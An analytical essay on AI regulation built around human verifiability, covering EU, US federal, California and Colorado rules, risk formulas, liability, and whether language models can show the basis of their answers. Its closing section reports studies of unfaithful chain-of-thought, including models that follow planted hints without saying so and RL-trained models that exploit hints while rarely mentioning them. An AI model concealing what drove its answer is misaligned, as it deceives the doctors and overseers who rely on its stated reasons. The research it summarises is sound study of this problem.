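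The filter never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. One example in the guidelines is software that looks for deviations in a company's past hiring decisions. It could qualify as a pattern detector, but it remains high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve any prediction or judgement. Most tools that score applicants or borrowers evaluate personal aspects, so this exclusion probably covers much of what the filter might otherwise exempt.

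Providers also cannot avoid high-risk classification by splitting a system into small parts. For example, one module might extract facts from asylum applications, another compare them with country reports and a third draft an assessment. The first module might be exempt alone, but the Commission looks at the modules' combined purpose and joint outputs, and treats the whole as one high-risk system. The same applies to AI agents that work together through linked actions. A procedural module keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. This matters for synthesised outputs because the conclusion may be hard to check even when each step is easy to check.

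Providers assess for themselves whether they qualify for the filter. Unlike a developer that relies on the American exemption, they must document the assessment before release and register the system in an EU database, so a regulator can at least find out that the exempt system exists. They must explain in the documentation which condition applies and why the system does not profile anyone. Authorities can ask to see the documentation, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

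The guidelines were still a draft in early December 2026. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission extended its consultation by a month, to 23 July, and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The final text will not be binding, because only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The start dates given earlier are later than the original ones. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that Regulation 2026/1744 delayed the duties for Annex III systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products were delayed by a year, to 2 August 2028.

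### "Solely" automated decisions under the GDPR

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

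The word "solely" makes human involvement decide whether Article 22 applies. In guidelines revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities said that oversight must be more than a token gesture, and that the person who carries it out needs the authority and competence to change the decision. They rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would let a bank avoid Article 22 by having a clerk click "approve" under every automated decision.

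The Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a negative assessment of a person known as OQ, and the lender refused OQ a loan. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. SCHUFA explained the general method but treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it made no decisions, because the lender decided whether to lend.

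The Court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had observed that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score is too low. The Court of Justice was also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. OQ could not then get an explanation from SCHUFA, which would have made no decision, or from the lender, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

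Under this ruling, Article 22 can apply even when a person makes the final decision. Whether it does depends on how recipients use the score. This test is closer to actual conduct than the AI Act's classification is, but the judgment does not specify how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing on it strongly. The test is also awkward for the agency, because its legal duties may depend on how much independent judgment its customers exercise.

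### What a reviewer must do in California

California has turned the human's role into a definition. Its regulations on automated decision-making technology, made under the state's privacy law, start to apply to businesses on 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making on matters such as jobs, housing, loans, education and health care. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that technology does this when a business uses its output to make such a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a human reviewer must meet three requirements:

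- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

Suppose software gives a job applicant 42 out of 100. The software falls outside the definition if the recruiter knows what the score measures, reads the application as well, and is free to interview the applicant despite the score. The business then owes none of the duties for such technology. Otherwise, it must tell the applicant in advance that it will use the software and give the applicant access to information about how the software reached its output. It must usually also let the applicant either opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, though some hiring tools are exempt from this requirement.

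The California test is more demanding than the Cures Act's device test in one respect, because it requires someone to carry out the review, whereas the Cures Act requires only that the developer intend to make review possible. The California test also covers fairly well two of the conditions for verification set out earlier, access and competence. But it sets no minimum time, so a recruiter who has to get through 300 applications in an afternoon could claim to have analysed each one.

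A 2024 draft of the California Privacy Protection Agency's rules would have covered more software, including technology whose output was a "key factor" in a human's decision. A score could therefore have fallen under the rules even if a person weighed it against other things. The agency dropped this provision in 2025. Under the final version, a business can avoid the rules by employing reviewers, but an applicant may find it hard to learn that the reviews are poor, because the business doesn't have to disclose that it used software outside the definition.

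### Federal agencies and the "principal basis"

The US federal government applies another test to its own use of AI. Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in April 2025, classifies AI as "high-impact" when its output serves as a "principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights or safety. This includes effects on civil liberties, health, and access to housing, credit or government services.

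For high-impact AI, an agency must test the system before use, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train the people who operate it. It must also provide human oversight and a way for people to appeal. An agency that cannot meet these requirements must stop using the system unless it grants a waiver. These rules do not directly bind private companies.

The OMB memorandum's "principal basis" test concerns the part an output plays in a decision, while the similar phrase in the Cures Act, "rely primarily," concerns whether a professional is able to avoid relying on the software. Suppose a caseworker could read the whole file but decides from the score alone. The software might meet the FDA's standard of disclosure, but the score would still be a principal basis under the OMB test.

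The memorandum also states that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so appointing a reviewer does not by itself take a system out of that category. Considering other evidence does not do so either, because the phrase "a principal basis", rather than "the principal basis", allows a decision to have more than one. The test's weakness is that the agency judges its own reliance on the AI, and the memorandum does not explain how to measure a score's contribution to a caseworker's decision.

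### Material influence in Colorado

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, but it never took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement on 14 May 2026. The new law starts on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. It covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services.

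The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to technology that "materially influences" such a decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people or by recommending what to do. A deployer must give notice that it uses the technology. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain the technology's role within 30 days and let the person correct inaccurate data. The person can also ask for "meaningful human review", but the deployer only has to provide it as far as is commercially reasonable.

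Colorado's statute defines human review in unusual detail. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, and consider the primary evidence where it is available. They must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limits and the main factors behind it. The statute also requires that they "not default to the system output", making it one of the few laws to address automation bias in the reviewer's conduct. But the review comes after a decision has gone against someone, so it does not lower the level of regulation.

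In Colorado, a human check before the decision can have that effect, though less reliably than in California. The law firm ZwillGen points out that Colorado doesn't automatically exclude every decision that a person reviews. It thinks a business might still argue that a tool has no material influence if a reviewer actually examines every output and the relevant inputs, and then uses independent judgement.

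The state's Attorney General has to decide what would prove this. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposed two standards in August. Both presume that an output was influential if it concerned the individual, the decision-maker saw it or used it to screen information, and the final decision was consistent with it. They differ in how a business can rebut the presumption.

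Under Standard 1, an output is exempt only if its impact was trivial. A business could show, for example, that the decision-maker never saw the output or recorded a judgement before seeing it. Recording a judgement first is strong evidence of independence, because a score cannot influence someone who has not seen it, but it requires the person to do all the work that the tool was supposed to save. Under Standard 2, an output is exempt if other information played a significantly larger role. The business would show that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial other information that supported the outcome, understood the subject and had the authority to decide. This standard is easier to meet but provides weaker evidence of independence, because someone who sees a low score first may read the rest of the file looking for reasons to agree with it.

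The Attorney General's interim draft of 6 October adopted Standard 2, and the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, approved of that choice. But in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects to the presumption on the Chamber's behalf. The presumption applies even when a trained reviewer reaches the same conclusion as the tool on independent grounds. Crenshaw therefore argues that it confuses correlation with causation and weakens the incentive to review at all.

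Crenshaw has a point about the logic. Suppose a tool is wrong in five cases out of 100. A perfect reviewer agrees with it 95 times and a reviewer who never looks agrees 100 times, so agreement in any single case is almost no evidence of whether anyone checked. The business could tell the two reviewers apart by how they handled the five errors, but it usually doesn't know which cases those are. The SCHUFA test has the same problem, since lenders might follow a score closely because it is accurate.

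The objection is weaker as a reason to abolish the presumption. The business has access to the reviewer's notes and a rejected applicant does not, so it makes sense for the business to produce the evidence. A reviewer who did the work can use it to rebut the presumption, which preserves some incentive to review. The Attorney General must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027.

Colorado also excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review of administrative processing. The exclusion resembles the EU's treatment of indexing, but summarising is riskier. A summary of a 200-page benefits file leaves material out, and an official who reads only the summary cannot tell what is missing. Elsewhere, the statute limits a similar exclusion to systems that produce no score, ranking or other inference that materially influences a decision. Whether a selective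 summary counts as such an inference may become important as agencies and companies use language models to read their files.

### The rules compared

In the table, a "yes" to a rule's question favours less regulation. "Intention" means what the developer plans for its users, and "conduct" means what people do with the output.

| Rule | Question about the human | What the rule tests | What a "yes" changes |
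|---|---|---|---|
| US Cures Act exemption | Can a professional independently review the basis? | Intention to give users the ability | The software is not a device, if it meets the other criteria |
| EU AI Act, Annex III | None | Intended purpose of the system | Nothing |
| EU AI Act, exemption for pattern detection | Will a person properly review a discrepancy before changing a finished assessment? | Intention | The system is not high-risk, if it meets the other limits, but the provider must register it |
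| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | Does a person decide without drawing strongly on an automated score? | Conduct, with authority and competence | Article 22 does not apply |
| California regulations | Does a reviewer understand the output, analyse it with other information and have authority to change the decision? | Ability and conduct | The duties on automated decisions do not apply |
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | Do officials decide without using the output as a principal basis? | Conduct, as the agency judges it | The AI is not high-impact |
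| Colorado, interim draft rules | Did a competent person with authority independently analyse substantial other information? | Ability and conduct | The business can rebut the presumption of material influence and avoid the law's duties |

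## Why might verifiability be a sound basis for a risk tier?

The best reason to let a user's check lower a system's tier is that an error usually does no harm if someone notices it in time. The expected harm from an output is *p* × (1 − *d*) × *s*, the residual risk defined earlier. Halving the share of errors that users miss (1 − *d*) therefore reduces expected harm as much as halving the error rate (*p*), so a regulator who considers accuracy has the same reason to consider detection.

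A system that makes more errors can be safer if its users catch more of them. Suppose System A shows the relevant line of the label beside each drug warning, while System B gives only a risk score. A is wrong in 5% of cases, but its users catch 90% of the errors, so they miss errors in 0.5% of cases. B is wrong in 1% of cases, but its users catch only 20% of the errors, so they miss errors in 0.8% of cases. If the errors are equally harmful, a regulator who sets tiers by accuracy would put A, the safer system, in the stricter tier.

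A small drop in detection can reverse this result. If A's users catch 84% of its errors, the two systems are equally risky, and if they catch 70%, nearly twice as many errors get past A's users as past B's. A ten-point gain in detection also matters more when detection is already high. Going from 80% to 90% halves the uncaught errors, while going from 20% to 30% removes only an eighth of them. The case for a lower tier is therefore strongest when users catch nearly everything, but that is also when a regulator needs the most precise measurements.

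### What detection cannot offset

Severity can easily outweigh a good detection rate. If an uncaught error by A does more than 1.6 times as much harm as one by B, A is the riskier system. For example, if A recommends chemotherapy doses and B suggests appointment times, A's errors might be 100 times as harmful. A's users would then have to catch 99.84% of them to bring its risk down to B's, which is more than people reading a screen can be expected to catch.

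The formula also works only if users are as likely to notice a serious error as a trivial one, because an average detection rate doesn't distinguish between them. If the 450 errors that A's users catch are misspelt drug names and the 50 they miss are overlooked allergies, catching 90% of the errors would prevent almost none of the harm.

Engineers have long used a similar formula, though the car industry has moved away from it. In failure mode and effects analysis, a method for finding the ways a product or process can fail, manufacturers rated each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and detection, then multiplied the three ratings. A detection rating of 10 meant that inspection would probably miss the fault. Quality Digest (2020) describes a potentially fatal failure that inspectors usually catch. It scores 240, the same as an equally frequent failure that they rarely catch but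 that can only annoy the customer.

In their 2019 handbook, the American and German car industry associations replaced this score with a table in which severity counts most and detection least. Under the handbook, human inspection can earn a detection rating no better than 6, while an automatic check can earn a 2. Quality Digest illustrates the difference with a factory where workers had to position metal parts precisely under a drill. The factory added about $25 worth of wiring that stopped the drill from running unless the part was in place, and the positioning errors disappeared.

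The old score failed partly because its ratings were ranks. A death, rated 10, is more than three times as bad as an annoyance, rated 3. The expected-harm formula avoids this mistake if the regulator has real probabilities and realistic estimates of harm. Regulators rarely have these, so they will probably use ranks such as "high" and "low" instead. A limit on severity would help. Even the old method required engineers to address any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its total score. The US exemption has no such fixed limit. A program that ranks chemotherapy drugs can qualify, though the FDA can bring dangerous software back under device rules.

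### A tier that counts on the driver

The international car safety standard ISO 26262 also allows a lower risk tier for a hazard when people can act to avoid the harm. Engineers put each hazard in a class that determines how rigorously they must guard against it. The lowest class, QM, requires only ordinary quality management, and the others rise from A to D. The class depends on how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where the failure is dangerous, and whether people can avoid the harm through "timely reactions".

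*Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018), a report for the US road safety regulator, reproduces the table of classes. A failure that could kill in a common driving situation falls in class D if people can hardly control it, C if they normally can, and B if they easily can. A failure counts as normally controllable if at least 90% of drivers or other road users can usually avoid the harm, according to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*.

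Brewer and colleagues applied the standard to systems that keep a car in its lane. In one kind of car, the automation controls both steering and speed, but the driver must be ready to take over at once. Four of the five hazards they studied fell in class B if the driver was paying attention and in class D if not. The fifth, in which the system steers the car out of its lane, was in class D either way. The researchers treated inattention as foreseeable misuse unless the car's design ensured that the driver stayed engaged. The driver's ability to take over was therefore not enough to put the four hazards in class B; the manufacturer also had to secure the driver's attention.

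That approach helps with the objection that detection varies by user and setting, so no single estimate of *d* fits everyone. Specialists in a quiet clinic might catch 95% of System A's errors, while junior doctors on a night shift catch 60%. The rate of uncaught errors would be 0.25% for the specialists and 2% for the junior doctors, so the same software would be eight times as risky at night.

ISO 26262 handles such variation by giving a hazard the worst class it receives in any driving scenario. A regulator could similarly use the lowest detection rate among the foreseeable settings, though few systems would then earn a lower tier. It could instead limit the lower tier to certain users and uses, as the FDA does, but this works only if buyers respect the limits. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) argues that the provider of a high-risk diagnostic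 aid must anticipate that a busy doctor will rely on it too much. On that view, a developer can't base its estimate of the detection rate on an ideal user.

The word "timely" in the car standard also matters, because detection helps only if it comes before the harm is irreversible. In simulator studies cited by Brewer and colleagues, drivers braked 0.8 to 1.5 seconds later than usual after less than an hour of automated driving. At 100 km/h, a car travels 22 to 42 metres during that delay. The US exemption deals with this problem by excluding urgent decisions.

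A tier could reasonably give more credit for checking when an error missed at first can still be corrected later. If a program recommends the wrong drug for high blood pressure and the doctor misses the error, they may notice it at the next appointment. If the first check catches 80% of such errors and the follow-up catches half the rest in time to prevent serious harm, the two checks together catch 90%. A surgeon may have a month to review a recommendation to remove an organ, but can't undo the removal if the review misses an error.

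### Scarce scrutiny

Regulators have limited staff, so one argument for using verifiability is that they should concentrate on systems whose users can't protect themselves. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q9 (R1) on quality risk management* (2023), which covers the manufacture of medicines, recommends handling lower risks less formally to free resources for higher ones. Teichmann gives a similar reason why the AI Act leaves most AI unregulated. If two systems are equally accurate but users can check only one, a regulator will probably prevent more harm by spending an hour on the one they can't check.

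However, an exemption saves the developer fees while leaving hospitals to pay for the time users spend finding errors. If each check takes five minutes, System A's users will spend more than 800 hours checking 10,000 outputs to find 450 errors. Users' checks are also an inefficient way to catch recurring errors, because a doctor who catches one may protect only one patient, whereas a test before release can reveal it for everybody.

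A supporter can reply that a doctor knows things no test before release could cover, such as that the patient stopped taking a drug yesterday. This is true, but it means users and regulators tend to catch different errors. It is a good reason to reduce scrutiny of verifiable systems, but a weaker one to end it.

The comparison with books is more persuasive. Publishers don't need device clearance for a medical textbook or a printed guideline, although a doctor can harm a patient by following bad advice in one. It would be odd to regulate software that finds and displays a page more strictly than the page itself. But every reader of a textbook sees the same text, so a correction can help all of them, whereas a program may write an answer for one patient that nobody else reads. The comparison therefore works well for the drug warning that links to a label, but poorly for the synthesised cancer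 report.

### Who answers for a missed error

Supporters of the exemption can also argue that a doctor who can review a program's advice remains responsible for the decision, as with advice from a colleague. Licensing boards and courts already hold doctors to account, so regulating the program as well may add little where the doctor can exercise independent judgement.

A person can be held responsible for an AI system without having any real control over it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a manager who is responsible in name but neither understands the system nor can change it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) warns that such arrangements can create an illusion of human control. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, describe the related worry that clinicians and patients become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for an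 opaque system's failures. Independent review is a reasonable response because it lets doctors judge the advice, but it only helps those who have time to do it.

The person who checks an output is often not the one harmed by a missed error. If a doctor misses an error, the patient bears the harm, and if a bank clerk misses one, an applicant can lose a loan. The expected-harm formula does not show whether the checker has a reason to make the effort. Liability can provide one, and *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) uses an economic model to work out when it does.

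In the paper's model, an expert such as a doctor chooses between a safe course and a risky one. The risky course benefits the expert but may do greater harm to someone else. An AI system recommends one of the two. Its recommendation is either reliable, and therefore right, or a hallucination, which is right half the time by chance. The expert can pay to check the output. A check exposes a hallucination with some fixed probability and never flags a reliable output. The developer can spend money on accuracy, but the expert cannot see how much it has spent and knows only the general state of the technology. The expert's reputation suffers if the risky course does harm, and the expert and the developer can both afford to pay full damages.

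De Chiara and colleagues mostly consider risky actions that would not be worth taking without further information. If the expert is liable for the harm, the expert checks exactly as much as is best for society, because the same person bears both the effort of checking and the harm from a missed error. The expert ignores a very inaccurate system, follows a very accurate one without checking, and checks only systems in between.

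De Chiara and colleagues illustrate their results with invented numbers, in which a check catches 80% of hallucinations and costs a hundredth as much as the harm. Their formulas imply that a liable expert checks advice to take the risky course only if the system's recommendations are right between about 57% and 95% of the time. If the developer is liable instead, the expert in this illustration never checks such advice, because the developer pays for the harm and the damage to the expert's reputation is too small to make checking worthwhile.

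If the expert is liable, however, the developer spends nothing on accuracy, because it pays no damages and cannot charge more for an improvement that buyers can't see. De Chiara and colleagues find that expert liability can produce the better overall result only if it leads experts to check and the checking is worth its cost. Once the technology is accurate enough, developer liability is always better, because experts would not check under either rule and only a liable developer keeps improving the system. In this model, the case for relying on the user's check weakens as AI improves.

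The model deals with damages after harm, so it doesn't directly show how to set a tier. It also leaves out automation bias, since its experts know how good their checks are and check whenever it benefits them. Real experts may check less. De Chiara and colleagues add that if either side could not afford the damages, regulation before release might be necessary.

They also find that if the system's accuracy is public, making the expert liable leads to both efficient checking and efficient spending on accuracy, because buyers will pay for improvements they can see. A lower tier for verifiable systems would therefore be easier to defend if developers had to publish independently confirmed accuracy figures, which the US exemption does not require.

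The other result is that experts who bear all the harm themselves check efficiently without any liability rule, as when a company uses AI to write its own internal software. The US exemption fits awkwardly with this result. It covers software for professionals, whose patients bear most of the harm, and excludes software for patients, who have the strongest reason to check. The people competent to check are often not the people with a reason to, and the exemption is based only on competence.

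### Rewarding developers who show their sources

A rule based on verifiability gives developers a reason to be open, as with the depression program described earlier. Disclosure can be useful even if few doctors read it, since researchers and rival companies can also look for mistakes.

De Chiara and colleagues argue that when users get better at catching hallucinations, a liable developer may make its system less accurate, because it expects to pay for fewer mistakes. If experts check and catch 80% of hallucinations, the developer gains only a fifth as much from each improvement in accuracy as it would if nobody checked. Some reduction in spending on accuracy is reasonable, since a caught error does little harm. But the developer ignores what greater accuracy is worth to the expert, so it may cut too far. An exemption could make this worse if it also removed an outside review of accuracy.

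The reward may also be partly unnecessary. In the model, the developer already has a commercial reason to make checking easy, because it lets them charge more and leads more people to adopt the system. In practice this incentive is probably weaker, because a hospital manager may choose the software while doctors check its outputs. Wider adoption can also increase the total number of missed errors. If people use System A twice as often as System B because they can check it, they will miss 100 errors from A for every 80 from B, even though A is safer per output.

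### Counting a safeguard before requiring it

The objection that best supports the European approach is that checking is itself a safeguard, while a tier determines which safeguards a system must have. Two systems can rank differently by inherent risk, before users check the outputs, than by residual risk, after they check. If errors are equally harmful, System A has five times the inherent risk of System B because it makes five times as many errors. But B has 1.6 times the residual risk of A because its users miss more errors.

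A regulator who sets the tier by residual risk would put A in the lower one because its users catch 90% of its errors. The developer might then escape the duties that help keep detection high, such as monitoring how people use the system and warning them about its weaknesses. If detection fell to 60%, 2% of A's outputs would be uncaught errors, four times as many as when the regulator classified it. The AI Act avoids this problem. Article 9(5) requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce its residual risk to an acceptable level, and the provider can presumably use good evidence of human checking to show that it has. But the system stays in the high-risk class, so the provider still has to monitor it.

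Other fields do not separate the two kinds of risk so strictly. In medicine manufacturing, the European Medicines Agency notes that some tools factor the ability to detect a harm into risk estimates, and it also lists better detection as a way to control risk. ISO 26262 takes the driver's reactions into account before setting the class. Some mixing may be unavoidable, since even an estimate of inherent risk has to assume that the user has some ordinary competence.

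The objection has less force against verifiability than against detection. A link from a warning to the drug's label is part of the product, and a regulator can require the developer to keep it there. A doctor's habit of following the link can fade even if the software doesn't change. A regulator could therefore count the link when it sets the tier without assuming that doctors will always use it. But the link helps catch errors only if doctors follow it, so the regulator would still need an estimate of *d* to decide how much weight to give it. The developer could supply one by measuring detection after release.

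## Can a language model show the basis of its answer?

The US exemption depends on whether a professional can review the basis of a recommendation, but the Cures Act does not define "basis". The basis of software's answer to a medical question could be the sources the answer cites, the argument it presents, or the computation that produced it. These three match in a simple rule-based program but can differ in a language model.

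*From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (Xu, 2026) uses the example of apixaban, a drug that prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. The usual dose is 5 mg twice a day. The label recommends 2.5 mg twice a day if the patient meets at least two of three conditions: being 80 or older, weighing 60 kg or less, and having a blood creatinine level of at least 1.5 mg/dL, which can indicate weak kidneys. Xu's patient meets all three, being 82 and weighing 58 kg, with a creatinine level of 1.7 mg/dL.

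A programmer can turn that part of the label into a rule. The program would recommend the lower dose, link to the label as its source, and list the conditions the patient meets as its argument. The list also describes the computation accurately, because the program only compares three numbers with three thresholds. If the programmer had typed 50 kg instead of 60 kg, a doctor could spot the mistake by comparing the screen with the label.

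A language model writes its answer one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it calculates the probability of each possible next token and picks one. The calculation uses billions of numbers learned in training, and a doctor could not find the label's rule among them. The model can still cite the label and write out the three conditions, perhaps correctly. But the doctor can't tell whether the model used those conditions to reach the dose or reached it another way, such as by repeating the most common dose in its training text.

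### Three ways to fail independent review

Xu's paper is about legal liability for generative AI in medicine, particularly in the care of children. In its invented version of the apixaban case, a language model reads the patient's details correctly but recommends the full 5 mg, says the patient does not qualify for a lower dose, and cites guideline language that does not exist. A busy doctor approves the dose, and the patient has a severe haemorrhage. Xu argues that generative models fail the test of independent review in three ways, which concern the computation, the citations and the model's uncertainty.

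Xu argues that the real basis of a language model's answer is its token-by-token probabilities, which nobody can present as a chain of reasoning for a clinician to inspect. Any explanation the model writes afterwards comes from the same process, so it can also be fluent but wrong.

This is a fair description of the technology, but unless "basis" means the computation, it does not show that language models fail the legal test. Seeing the probabilities would probably not help, either. A doctor who learned that the model had given "5" a probability of 90% and "2.5" a probability of 8% would still not know whether it had taken the patient's kidneys into account. Xu's own proposals include logging these probabilities where developers have access to them, so the main problem is that they are not reasons.

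Xu objects that systems that search for documents and cite them may cite a source that doesn't exist, or a real source that doesn't support the claim. Xu considers the second error more insidious because a clinician cannot see it without opening the source.

But opening the source is part of what independent review means. In Xu's case, a doctor who looked up the apixaban label could have found the error in about a minute, without knowing how the model works. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how often citations fail and how long they take to check, and both vary between systems. It is much stronger for the cancer report, with its several dozen studies, than for a dose that depends on one label.

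Xu's last objection is that a generative system usually presents a single confident recommendation without showing how uncertain it is. The software may then comply with the letter of the FDA's guidance even though the doctor doesn't know that a different answer was almost as likely.

This seems the easiest of the three problems to reduce. It isn't specific to language models, since any risk calculator can display a number without a margin of error. A developer could show alternatives, point out missing test results, or run the same question several times and report whether the answers agree. None of these would fully solve it. A model can give the same wrong answer every time, and a token's probability measures how likely a piece of text is, which can differ greatly from how likely a treatment is to be right.

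Xu also proposes a secure log of each model version, question, retrieved document and answer. The log would record what happened, but not why. It would help an investigator establish whether a cited guideline existed and whether the system had retrieved it. But it would mostly help after something had gone wrong, whereas independent review has to happen before the doctor acts.

### The comparison with a colleague

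Only the objection about computation would rule out every language model, but doctors routinely take advice from people whose brains they cannot inspect. If a kidney specialist recommends the lower dose of apixaban and cites the label, a family doctor can read the label and check the patient's age, weight and blood test against it. The dose is right whether the specialist worked through the conditions or remembered a similar patient. A doctor can judge a language model's advice by its evidence in the same way.

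The FDA's guidance is consistent with this reply, because the plain-language account it recommends for Criterion 4 does not include a trace of the computation. The account can apparently describe the approach just by naming the machine-learning technique.

The FDA also wants doctors to see how the software applied its logic to the patient, which is harder to show with a language model. The developer of the apixaban rule can guarantee that such a display is accurate because it comes directly from the rule. A language model's developer cannot guarantee the accuracy of a display that the model writes.

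Some developers cannot even supply the plain-language account. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* points out that vendors of commercial models may not disclose their training data and sometimes do not give a precise version number. A company that builds a medical tool on such a model can't tell doctors whether the training data came from patients like theirs. It can test the finished tool and publish the results, but the vendor may later update the model, and the results would then apply only to an earlier version of the tool. A regulator could address this by requiring a fixed version, which would be much easier than making the model's computation intelligible.

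The reply works when a doctor can settle the question with evidence independent of the model, as in matching a prescription to a label, finding the relevant part of a guideline, or pointing out that two entries in a patient's record conflict. It also works for suggesting possible diagnoses. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee family doctors in Germany, found that they typically formed their own view before consulting a language model. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." If the model suggests a rare disease that the doctor overlooked, the doctor can order a test for it regardless of how the model produced the suggestion.

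The reply is weaker when the answer depends on a judgement the doctor cannot practically repeat, such as which studies to include in the cancer report and how to weight them.

A language model can hardly show the basis of its answer when the answer is an estimate. Suppose a model reads a patient's notes, puts the chance of readmission to hospital at 30%, and lists the patient's age, weak heart and two recent falls as reasons. All of these may be true, but a doctor can't derive the 30% figure from them. The best evidence for the estimate is how accurate the model's earlier estimates were. A doctor who accepts it on that evidence is relying on the software's tested accuracy, which is what a regulator would examine if the software were classed as a medical device.

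The comparison also leaves out how often doctors follow a specialist's advice without checking it. They can reasonably do this because the specialist has a licence and a reputation, can answer questions, and may be sued for a bad mistake. Trust between colleagues therefore depends partly on regulation. A doctor who trusts a language model in the same way is relying primarily on the model, and the exemption is not meant for software that developers intend doctors to use like that. The comparison supports the exemption only where doctors look at the evidence.

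### Whether written reasoning reflects the real cause of an answer

A model's stated reasons may not show how it reached its answer, which matters when a doctor can't repeat the judgement and relies on those reasons instead. Suppose a doctor suspects gout and says so when asking a model about a patient's swollen toe. The model answers "gout" and gives a sensible rationale based on the symptoms and a blood test. If the model chose gout because the doctor had suggested it, its answer isn't an independent second opinion, even though it seems like one. The doctor can't discover this by reading the rationale, because the medical argument may be sound either way.

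Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives models a prompt that warns against two kinds of unfaithfulness: including something that does not represent the real reasoning, and leaving out something that affected the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats reasoning as faithful when information from the prompt reaches the answer only through the written reasoning.

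Researchers often test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, first without a hint and then with one that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers can check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Anthropic used this method in its 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when hints changed the models' answers in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a doctor should not take length as a sign that the reasoning is faithful. In another part of the study, models trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) learned to exploit hints more often but mentioned doing so less than 2% of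 the time.

Those models are now old, and Young's results for newer ones are better but very uneven. Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions, using the same six categories of hint, five of which consisted of added text. In about a third of the runs with a text hint, the model switched to the hinted answer. When it did, its reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time on average, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. So in about a tenth of all runs with a text hint, the hint changed the answer and the reasoning did not acknowledge it. Larger models were not reliably more faithful.

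One of Young's hints resembles the gout example. It was a statement that a Stanford professor with expertise in the subject believed a particular answer. When this hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged the influence only 53.9% of the time. The figure was 35.5% when the hint was instead a statement that the model had given that answer in an earlier conversation.

These percentages depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. The figures above come from an AI judge that decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Young also used a more lenient method, which searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of AI judges. Under this method, the acknowledgement rate for the professor's opinion was 97.3%. A model can easily mention the professor and then present its answer as the result of its own analysis, and the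 lenient method would count this as faithful. The difference in definition may also help explain why DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's, though Young's hints were also more explicit and the model may have changed.

For a doctor, the most worrying result may be the difference between the reasoning and the final answer. In a rougher comparison based on keywords, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A doctor who reads only the final answer would usually see no sign of the hint, even when the model had discussed it at length in its reasoning. Developers could reduce this problem by displaying the full reasoning, but the models Young tested typically wrote about 800 to 3,800 tokens of it per question, which is a lot to read for one multiple-choice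 answer.

Planted hints in exam questions are artificial, and most patients' records contain nothing like them. But *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. One sign of it is that a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions and supports it with a different argument each time. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when asked the reverse. Something other than the stated arguments is probably driving the answers. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful in this study, but not entirely so.

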